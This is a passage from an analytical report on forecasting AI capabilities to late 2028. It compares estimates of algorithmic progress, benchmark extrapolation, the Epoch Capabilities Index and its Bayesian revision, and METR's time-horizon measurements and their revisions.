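MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, produced much higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Scher took capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines ten benchmarks into one index, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each index level, he found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of progress at that level.

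The median rate across levels was 16 times a year, a halving time of about three months. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was about 60 times a year, a halving time of about two months. His overall estimate for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The rates at individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest came from a level that Grok 3 reached first, using an exceptional amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but methods hadn't improved that much in a week. A commenter argued that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher excluded both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely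 to be tuned to the benchmarks and to reason at length before answering. Even so, their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were close. Scher forecast a 20-fold gain and the commenter a 13-fold gain.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because competitors already know that a capability is achievable, and often know something about how to achieve it. They can also train a smaller model on a strong model's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example was DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. But Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let a developer use the same compute to surpass the best existing model.

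The frontier rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how much compute today's best model would have needed with last year's methods. Usually nobody has trained such a model, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones. A projection of the best model in November 2028 should use the frontier rate. The catch-up rate is for projecting how much compute other developers would need by then to reproduce today's capabilities. If reproducing a model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, a catch-up rate of 16 times a year reduces this to about 2.4 × 10^24 by the election. At 60 times a year, it falls to 1.9 × 10^23, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The higher rate is based on only about two years of data, and it seems doubtful that it will last another two.

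The 2025 frontier estimate may also include some distilled models. Ho and colleagues left out those they knew about, but developers rarely disclose whether a model learned from another. Adding the known distilled models back lowered the central estimate only from 6× to 5× per year, so they cannot explain most of the difference from Scher's result. Scher also used a different index and, at each capability level, the model trained with the least compute.

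### What the rates imply over 704 days

The table carries each rate forward for 704 days, or about 1.93 years.

| Gain per year | Halving time | Gain over 704 days | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 16 months | 2.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown) |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 8-fold | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 32-fold | Models at the capability frontier (Ho and colleagues, 2025) |
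| 10× | 3.6 months | 85-fold | Best guess for all training, including post-training (Epoch AI) |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 210-fold | Catching up, median (MIRI) |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 2,700-fold | Catching up, weighted average (MIRI) |

Epoch AI guesses that algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Over 704 days, that range compounds to a gain of between 4-fold and 1,900-fold, which is far wider than the range for training compute.

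If the compute of the largest training run grows fivefold each year, it will be 22 times today's level by the election. Including algorithmic progress, effective compute would be about 190 times today's level if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold each year, and about 700 times if it grows sixfold. Using MIRI's figures for algorithmic progress would give between 4,700 and 60,000 times, but this would assume that developers can advance the frontier as fast as others catch up with it.

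### Why compute and algorithms do not simply multiply

Multiplying C by G assumes that the two factors are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without various improvements made since 2012. Most changes alone saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still left the total under 100-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

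Much of the difference may come from improvements that save more compute in larger training runs. The main one is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to figures Epoch AI quotes from the study, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

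Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

If this is right, part of what looks like steady invention comes from growth in compute, and slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. A forecaster who lowers the compute growth rate but not the algorithmic rate would then overestimate progress. The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. The study's example is a series of Transformers that use more compute each year and activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. Past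 gains over a 2012 design therefore don't guarantee gains over 2026 designs.

The study's main result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, because its models had at most 29 million parameters and its LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI quotes a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from extrapolating the work to 10^23 FLOP, which suggests how sensitive the result is to the extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data contributed more than scale.

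Changes in training data make algorithmic progress harder to measure. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of the progress comes from replacing raw web text with filtered and machine-written material. Epoch AI finds this plausible, partly because the design differences between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 seem too small to explain the gain. The two models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would imply a million-fold improvement. Writing training data with a large model also uses compute, which usually isn't counted in the new model's total, so developers who spend more compute this way appear to have more efficient final training runs.

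Post-training causes a similar problem. Scher left out its compute because he believed it was under 10% of pre-training compute for most of his models. That will be harder to justify in 2028 if reinforcement learning keeps growing, since the estimates would include the gain in capability but omit much of the compute behind it. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use. In one of Scher's comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but cost more to run because it wrote longer answers. A calculation that counts only training compute omits that added running cost.

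Finally, algorithmic research uses compute. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training at OpenAI, said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, so finding the useful ones takes large experiments. Chips used for these experiments aren't available for the final training run. Hernandez and Brown also thought that growing investment was probably important for sustaining the rate of progress they measured, noting that private funding for AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. A constant rate to 2028 may therefore require research budgets to keep growing, unless AI systems take over enough of the work to compensate.

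### A million-fold by the end of the presidential term

A claim by David Sacks shows how much such a product depends on how its factors are defined. In May 2025 Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on the *All-In* podcast that models, chips and data centres "will all be 100 times more powerful in four years". He equated the four years with the end of the presidential term and multiplied the three factors to get "a million x increase".

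A hundredfold rise in four years means growing 3.2 times a year. The next table compares that rise with the measured trends, each continued for four years.

| Component | Claim | Measured trend over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 100-fold | 81-fold at 3× a year, 1,300-fold at 6× |
| Speed of a single chip | 100-fold | 4-fold at 1.41× a year |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world | 100-fold | 28- to 39-fold at 2.3× to 2.5× a year |

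Sacks's figure for algorithms is reasonable and may even be low, but his figure for chips is far above the trend. He also described the third factor as the raw compute available. If he meant total computing power, that factor already includes the improvement in chips, and multiplying by chips again counts it twice. Without the double counting, his figures give a 10,000-fold increase.

The claim seems more plausible if it refers to the largest training run. If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold (15^4) in four years. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year instead, the four-year increase is about 800,000-fold (30^4), close to a million. But the term ends in January 2029, about three years and eight months after the episode, and by then the increases would be only about 20,000-fold and 270,000-fold.

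Sacks, however, was talking about chips and data centres in general, not the compute of one training run. Many companies share that total capacity and use most of it for experiments and for serving customers, so new data centres might serve more users without making any model more capable. Multiplying the table's growth in total capacity by the two algorithmic rates gives an increase of about 2,300-fold to 51,000-fold over four years. This is still a loose measure, because the algorithmic rates describe training and much of the capacity runs finished models.

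In the equation that Ho and colleagues used, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a million times the compute would not make a model a million times as capable. With k at 0.168, it would add 0.168 × ln(10^6), or about 2.3 units, which is a little more than twice the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The improvement looks much larger when measured by time horizon. By the study's rough conversion, a gain of 2.3 units would let models complete tasks about 5,000 times as long.

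Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI reported by a 25-fold efficiency gain. Over those six years, the field went from recognising objects in photographs to defeating the best human Go players, but no test from the period would have measured that progress as a 7.5 million-fold improvement.

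## Projecting benchmark scores and capability indices

Forecasters can also extrapolate benchmark results directly, without modeling compute or algorithms. For a percentage score, they have to get the shape of the curve right as well as how fast it rises.

### Forecasting a single benchmark

Converting each benchmark score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns the usual S-curve into a straight line. A score of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, 50% has 0, and 90% has 2.2. If capability improves steadily, the log-odds rise by the same amount each year, so a forecaster can extend the line.

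Extending a straight line through the log-odds works badly while scores are low, because a small error in the score then causes a large error in the log-odds. Suppose the best model answers 1 question out of 100 correctly, and a year later the best answers 2. The line reaches 50% after another 5.5 years. If the second model had guessed one more answer correctly, the line would reach 50% after 3.1 years. If the best score instead rises from 40% to 60% in a year, the line reaches 90% after another 2.2 years, and one more correct answer brings that date forward by only two months. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the hardest new tests. Low scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to interpret, because guessing among four options scores about 25%, so a model that scores 27% may be able to answer almost none of the questions without guessing.

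Benchmark scores measure capability less precisely near the top of the S-curve. In a toy model of FrontierMath Tier 4 from the post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% locates an AI model on the Epoch Capabilities Index to within ±0.75 points, but a score of 95% locates it only to within ±4 points. The curve's steepness is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% to about 0.05 at 95%. The same noise in the score therefore produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large.

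Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so many tests that separate the best models of December 2026 will probably no longer do so by the election. Even a correct forecast of a 99% score on one of these tests would then reveal little about the models.

### Six methods compared

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two fit an S-curve directly to the scores, using either training compute or release date as the input. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from compute or date, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

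The researchers tried two general measures. The first was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The second was PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

The backtest covered 38 models with results on six benchmarks, sorted by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. Errors counted only for models at the frontier, meaning that no earlier model had scored higher. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses, in percentage points.

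| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted frontier scores best, and Pimpale and colleagues suggest that it is a proxy for both compute and better algorithms. But when they predicted scores for all models in each later group, release date gave the largest error of the four predictors, at 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for PC-1. Small and large models come out in the same month, so the date alone is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's score.

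The backtest includes few frontier models, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 may be due to chance. Each test also projected only as far as the next group of releases, and errors over two years could be much larger.

The researchers based their actual forecasts on release date and Elo, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating, while its compute is usually secret. One benchmark they forecast was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems checked by human reviewers. Results on it depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into the tools, prompts and retries around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one.

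They therefore made two forecasts for early 2026. The low-elicitation forecast, from 17 models they ran themselves, was 54%. The high-elicitation forecast, which added public leaderboard results, was 87%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 55% and 85%.) They warned that both forecasts might be too low, because the method did not account for the gains from letting models reason for longer.

Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a few points below the high forecast and within the method's usual error. But the benchmark turned out to be unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore lose up to 16 points despite solving the problems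 correctly, whereas the forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. Because these flaws push scores in opposite directions, nobody can tell how much of the forecast's success was luck.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks saturate at different times, so building a longer series requires connecting them. Ho and colleagues do this using models that have scores on more than one benchmark. They fit the S-curve equation introduced earlier, score = σ(α(C − D)), to estimate a capability C for each model and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark.

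For example, suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and A's difficulty is set to 0.

- Model X took only A and scored 73%. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1.
- Model Y scored 88% on A, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on B, which puts it 1 unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 3.
- Model Z took only B and scored 73%, so its capability is 4.

Z is therefore 3 units above X, although they have no test in common. The numbers also imply the missing scores, which are 98% for Z on A and 12% for X on B. If the slopes are also unknown, the calculation requires more models with scores on both tests.

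The real calculation uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

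On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, yet the scores of record-setting models rise roughly in a straight line over time.

A single number per model leaves out some real differences. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models do the reverse. The predictions explain about 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and about 71% for those with more than 25. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these tests yet, so Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard the tests are.

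The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The method treats each benchmark as a single average score, so splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any new data.

### The extrapolation to October 2028

Frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years to project a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The increase from GPT-5 to that score would be about twice the increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

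To make the score easier to interpret, they converted it to a 50% time horizon. They fitted a line to models that METR had tested and obtained

time horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

in minutes. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives about three hours. For October 2028 they reported 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The next table uses the formula to add three years of progress to GPT-5's score, at the middle and both ends of the growth interval.

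| Growth per year | Capability score | Time horizon in hours | In weeks of 168 hours | In working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

The endpoints match the published interval exactly if a week means a calendar week of 168 hours. METR measures horizons in human working time, so a reader who takes the 17 weeks as working weeks would understate the projection by a factor of about four. In working weeks, the published interval is 11 to 125.

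The interval's whole width comes from uncertainty about the past growth rate. The two growth rates differ by 0.22 units a year, which over three years multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 3 × 0.22), or about 11. The published ends of the interval differ by nearly the same factor, 30 / 2.6, or about 11.5. The interval therefore appears not to allow for errors in the conversion formula or for a change in the trend.

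Either could change the projection considerably. The conversion explains 85% of the variation among the models used to check it, but those models had horizons of hours at most, and the projection applies it to horizons of hundreds or thousands of hours. If the true coefficient were 10% lower than 3.69 and GPT-5's horizon stayed the same, the projection in the middle row would fall from 1,330 hours to about 720.

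When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change once, their best fit put the change in April 2024 and the rate afterwards at 0.69 units a year, which is above the interval they used. They also made a forecast from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

The paper has some smaller inconsistencies. Its text gives an increase of 1.65 units, which would raise GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 4.30 rather than 4.4, while a figure caption gives an increase of 1.8. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 instead of from October gives an increase of about 1.75, which may explain both the 4.4 and the 1.8. The doubling time for horizons is about five months in the text but four in a footnote, and the formula supports four. The central estimate of 17 weeks is harder to explain, because it corresponds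 to a score of about 4.5 and is more than twice the 7.9 weeks that the central growth rate gives.

### A first check against the ECI

Epoch AI applies the same framework to newer data in the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets its arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

These two models can be used to convert between the scales. Ho and colleagues scored them 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 of their units equal 20 ECI points, and one unit equals about 23.8 points. The conversion matches other models' ECI scores fairly well. GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to 125.0, compared with its actual ECI of 126.2, and GPT-4.5's converts to 136.7, compared with 137.6. The largest gap among the models checked here is for Claude Opus 4, whose score converts to 140.7, compared with an actual ECI of 143.0.

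The translation is also approximate because the two GPT-5 scores come from different reasoning settings. The 150 was for the medium setting when the index launched, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but the 2.65 is for the high setting. If the medium setting is slightly weaker, one unit is worth slightly more than 23.8 points.

With this conversion, 0.55 units a year equals 13.1 ECI points a year. The table compares scores projected from GPT-5 at that rate with scores that Epoch AI published for later record-setting models.

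| Model | Release | Expected ECI | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.7 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167, compared with the projected 164. The forecast has held up for its first year, though it has been slightly too low. The shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty of individual scores. For example, Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the projected value.

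Epoch AI estimates that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Extending that trend to 7 November 2028 gives an ECI of about 196, and using the rate from Ho and colleagues gives about 193. The two estimates use overlapping data and much the same method, so their agreement adds little confidence.

Epoch AI publishes its trend only to 1 January 2027, when the line reaches 170 with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. A prediction interval gives the range in which a future observation should fall, so it is wider than a confidence interval, which covers only uncertainty in the fitted quantity. Epoch AI builds its interval by recalculating the index 500 times from resampled data, fitting a line each time, and adding the usual scatter of new record-setting models around the line. Ho and colleagues' interval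 for October 2028 does not include this scatter. Epoch AI still assumes that the straight line will continue.

An ECI of 196 is hard to interpret because it lies far beyond what current tests can measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists WeirdML and ARC-AGI with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. By the equation behind these figures, a model at 196 would score 98% on WeirdML and more than 99.9% on ARC-AGI. Placing a model at 196 would therefore require much harder tests, many of which nobody has written yet.

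### The revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI published a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry on moving the index to a Bayesian model. The S-curve equation is unchanged, but Epoch AI now estimates its parameters and their uncertainty differently.

The earlier approach used the single set of values that best matched the scores. The Bayesian model starts with a very wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty, then calculates how plausible each combination is given the scores. This produces a range of plausible capability values for each AI model. Epoch AI reports the mean as the AI model's ECI, along with a 90% credible interval, which contains the true value with 90% probability if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold.

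The new method also treats noise more carefully. Some benchmarks give more erratic results than others, so the model estimates a separate noise level for each. The noise shrinks near 0% and 100%:

standard deviation = 2s · √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If s is 5 percentage points, the noise at 95% is only 2.2 points, which partly offsets the loss of sensitivity near the top of the curve. A capability estimate based on a score of 95% is then about 2.3 times as uncertain as one based on a score of 50%. With constant noise, as in the toy model of FrontierMath, it is about five times as uncertain.

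Saturation can now also keep a model out of the index. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. As models improve, they will score within those limits on fewer existing benchmarks, so the index can extend to November 2028 only if researchers keep producing harder tests.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty on the new scale because Epoch AI fixes their scores by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, and is generally wider for models further from them. This was already true under the earlier method, where the 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. A model at 196 would be 46 points above GPT-5, more than twice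 the distance between the two fixed models.

The 14-point annual rate comes from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, before the revision. Scores can also shift between editions of the index when new benchmark results arrive, even for a model that nobody has retested. Anyone who scores a forecast in 2028 should therefore take both the starting and final values from the same edition.

### Are the units equal?

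Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. A straight-line forecast seems to depend on this, but benchmark scores alone are not enough to establish it.

Scores show which of two models did better on a test, but converting them into an amount of capability requires choosing a curve. With the S-curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as the same improvement as a rise from 50% to 73% on every benchmark, though no experiment has shown that these steps are equal. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, which has the same problem. People with higher IQ scores tend to do better on mental tasks, but nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

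On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (0.49 units) was nearly equal to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (0.56 units). Their formula for converting scores to time horizons gives about 4, 23 and 181 minutes for the three models, which makes the second step about eight times as large as the first. Rewriting the S-curve equation in terms of minutes would leave every predicted benchmark score the same, so benchmark results can't determine which scale measures capability in equal steps.

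Benchmark designers try to write tests that distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer tests respond to smaller differences in ability, the same improvement produces a bigger jump in scores. The slope α is supposed to correct for this, but it does so reliably only if all benchmarks follow curves of the same basic shape. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that improved mainly in those areas would appear to have improved more overall than it had.

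The best reply is that a forecast only needs a scale on which progress has been regular enough to predict later results, even if its units don't represent equal amounts of intelligence. Past data can show which scales meet that condition. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 took a little over five months and added 158 minutes to the horizon. If a forecaster in August 2025 had assumed that horizons would keep growing by the same number of minutes each year, they would have predicted about 9.5 hours by September 2026. 80,000 Hours put the real figure at more than 16 hours, so that forecast was too low, whatever the true units of capability are. A straight line on the capability scale, converted to time, gives about 27 hours, which is compatible with the 80,000 Hours figure.

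A commenter on Epoch AI's post launching the ECI argued that the index should track general progress better than time horizons do, because it draws on a larger and more varied set of data. A model gains ECI points by doing well on several benchmarks on which other models score poorly, whereas a longer time horizon mainly reflects consistent success on longer coding tasks.

This reply justifies extending a line that has been straight so far, but not saying that a model at 196 is a particular number of times as capable as a model at 167, or assuming that equal gains in ECI will bring equal gains in useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for employees.

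## Projecting the length of tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, so it is easier to understand than an ECI score for readers who don't know that index. Because the time horizon has no ceiling, forecasters can extend its trend to 2028 as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method using 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97, from the HCAST collection, take between one minute and about 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts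 data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 while keeping all its functions. Software scores every task.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The 2025 study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

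The model then attempts each task several times, with software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each model made around eight attempts per task in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six. METR fits an S-curve to the results, much like the one for benchmark scores, but with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

P(success) = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t))

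Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how sharply the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. Groups of similar tasks get less weight, so that many variants of one crossword puzzle don't dominate the result.

For example, suppose a model completes 88% of 15-minute tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks. These results lie on a curve with β = 0.5 and a 50% horizon of four hours. For 80% success, the expression inside σ has to equal 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.5 = 2.8 doublings shorter than four hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 35 minutes.

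The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line by regression. If another model comes out a year later with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is six months.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a team could share them out. METR wants long tasks like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

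### The 2025 result and its projection

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Kwa and colleagues then asked when models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings, which at seven months each is about four and a half years from early 2025. The central date is therefore around the middle of 2029, and they gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, month-long tasks would arrive only 3.3 doublings later, a delay of just under two years.

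The researchers also checked whether the trend depended on the choice of tasks. When they excluded the shortest tasks, horizons grew between 2023 and 2025 at within 11% of the rate for the whole period. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come with human time estimates, horizons doubled faster than every seven months. They also rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. These checks could detect only large differences in the trend, and Kwa and colleagues did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of work that a software engineer does.

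The projection also assumes that growth is exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). It decided against an S-curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, small changes in the measurements would enormously change the estimate of the curve's ceiling.

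### Why the doubling time changed

METR (2026) released a revised test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. METR removed 15 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives doubling times and, where METR published them, 95% confidence intervals.

| First year of data | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth, Time Horizon 1.1 |
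|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because they share data. METR could not retest models from before 2023, so it used the old estimates for those models in both calculations.

The 2023 and 2024 rows show faster growth under the new suite, even though the models are the same. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2023 is about 20% shorter under the new suite, which means 26% more doublings each year, although METR describes progress as 20% more rapid.

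Estimates for a single model can vary almost as much as the trend. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's original suite and 121 minutes on the new one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference version of the 2025 paper, put it at around 110 minutes. These figures are all within each other's margins of error.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the doubling times in the table by a few per cent at most.

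The choice of starting year matters far more. The trend starting in 2019 includes models that could do only a few seconds of work, which may not be very relevant to today's agents. The trend starting in 2024 uses the most relevant models but covers less than two years, and METR published no confidence interval for it.

Part of the apparent speed-up could also come from the way human time translates into difficulty. The newsletter Understanding AI suggested that GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, which is true only if a task that takes twice as long is twice as hard. Fithian's re-analysis dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and its horizons better predicted results left out of the fit. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small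 improvement in ability is enough to move a model's horizon across that whole range. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in 2023, near the bottom of the range, so trends that start with GPT-4 probably overstate how much models improved over the next two years.

Growth has remained fast above 30 minutes, though, where longer tasks do get harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite in February 2025. In March 2026, METR was testing Claude Mythos Preview, and it estimated that model's horizon at 16 hours or more. That is at least four doublings in about 13 months. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts each model's successes, particularly as researchers add longer tasks.

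### What the 50% and 80% thresholds measure

If an agent completes a task only half the time, people often wouldn't delegate it without checking the result. METR therefore also publishes 80% horizons, which were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons in the 2025 study. METR finds that both have grown at very similar rates.

The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon depends on β, so it varies from model to model. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.6. In February 2026, before the correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. A forecaster who divided a projected 50% horizon of 14.5 hours by five would have put this model's 80% horizon at nearly three hours.

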